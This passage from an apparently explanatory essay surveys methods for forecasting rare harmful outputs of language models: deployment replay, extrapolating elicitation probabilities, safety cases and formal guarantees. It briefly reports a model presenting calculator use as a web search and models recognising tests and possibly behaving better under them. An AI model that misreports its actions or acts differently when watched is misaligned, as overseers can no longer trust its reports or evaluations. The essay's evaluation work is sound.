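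Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that one prediction was much worse. GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 21 times as often as they forecast. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. Replaying conversations is still a clear improvement on invented test questions, but OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a failure could happen almost five times a day and stay below that limit.

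Replay also helps with models that can detect a test and may behave better as a result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional test material as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

An ordinary test can't distinguish a query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts from one that never does, so testers can learn more by asking the same query many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

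Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ

and find C and k by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q by two-thirds.

| The worst query in | −log₁₀ Q | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
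| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who asked 1,000 queries once each would probably see nothing wrong, but the forecast gives good reason to expect trouble at 100,000.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the experiments, they calculated a model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of replies. When they forecast the worst query in 90,000 from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the test sizes they tried. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time,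 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that rough is still far better than a clean test alone. The forecasts can also reveal a danger that only becomes apparent across many queries. If 100,000 users each have a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets it is 63%.

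The method makes some demanding assumptions. The pattern has to continue beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test set, but companies handle billions of queries. Ten results determine the whole forecast. Most importantly, the test queries and the later ones must come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. Testers also have to name the bad behaviour in advance to score it.

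Later methods make rare failures easier to measure, but testers still need to know p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of a model and reweighting them, much as the depot's engineers could test extra torn labels and reweight the results. The method estimates the risk for a given query, so a tester still has to know which queries people will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 12 models in which the estimated chance of a severe failure varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

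### Safety arguments and looking inside

If tests can't provide enough evidence, developers need other evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful systems to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with numbers to support it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers came to understand bridges better, through theory as well as by observing collapses.

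A safety case can combine test results with an analysis of how the system's parts fail. Suppose two detectors each miss one malicious request in 1,000. If they fail independently, only one malicious request in a million will get past both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this reasoning for groups of AI models, and think interpretability research might extend it to the parts of a single model. But the calculation assumes independent failures, and Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted that assumption. Researchers also don't yet understand large models well enough to divide them into parts with known failure rates.

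A developer might also cite its record of safe models. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the evaluator started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe models in a row, there would still be a 10% chance that the ninth falls short, even if all nine were equally difficult to make safe. Newer models are usually more capable, so 10% is probably too low.

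Combining these kinds of evidence makes a better case, but every argument depends on assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini suggest counting a false assumption as a failure, which gives a cautious limit:

chance of failure ≤ chance of failure if the assumptions hold + chance that one of them is false

If a safety case shows a failure rate of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is wrong, the safety case supports an upper limit of only about 1% on that rate. Better mathematics in the rest of the argument wouldn't change this.

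### Guarantees and the model behind them

Dalrymple and colleagues propose going further by building AI systems with safety guarantees. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it.

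A robot arm in the parcel depot, for example, must never touch a person. The world model covers the arm's speed, the delay in its sensors and how fast people move. If the arm always stops before anyone can reach it, a proof can show this for every position of the arm and the person. Engineers already use such methods for aircraft controllers and some robots.

The office agent is a much harder case. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. People also disagree about what counts as harm. For the farewell lunch, the model would have to cover allergies, restaurants, office friendships and what the guests would rather keep private. Better automatic theorem provers would help the verifier, but they wouldn't supply this model or the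 definition of harm.

Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real environment may differ. For a general-purpose system, neither the people who write the description nor the people who write the tests know what the tasks will be.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that the system is safe for n steps in the model gives a real chance of safety of at least

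(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the chance that the world model makes a wrong prediction at any one step, is one in 10,000, the chance that it predicts all 1,000 steps correctly is about 90%. To support a failure rate of one in a billion over the same 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a trillion. By the rule of three, showing this from a record of correct predictions alone would take about 3 trillion of them. The guarantee therefore needs strong independent reasons to trust the world model, such as well-tested physics. Engineers have such reasons when the model describes a robot arm, but not when it describes an office.

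They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This seems plausible, but it doesn't follow that people could check such a model. They concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. To avoid this problem, they propose proving safety for every way that people might behave, which can be very restrictive. For example, an agent that had to protect private information whatever the guests did could hardly send an invitation, because a guest might forward it.

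Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because if the depot's model assumes that nobody runs near the robot arm, the managers can put up a fence or have a sensor stop the arm when someone does.

Some guarantees need almost no world model because they concern only the system's own actions. For example, engineers could prove that a small program between the office agent and the bank blocks every payment that lacks a manager's approval. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety functions in separate, simple parts like this. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant has to provide the remaining protection. These barriers still cover only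 harms that someone foresaw, which is why Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted to verify what a system is trying to do.
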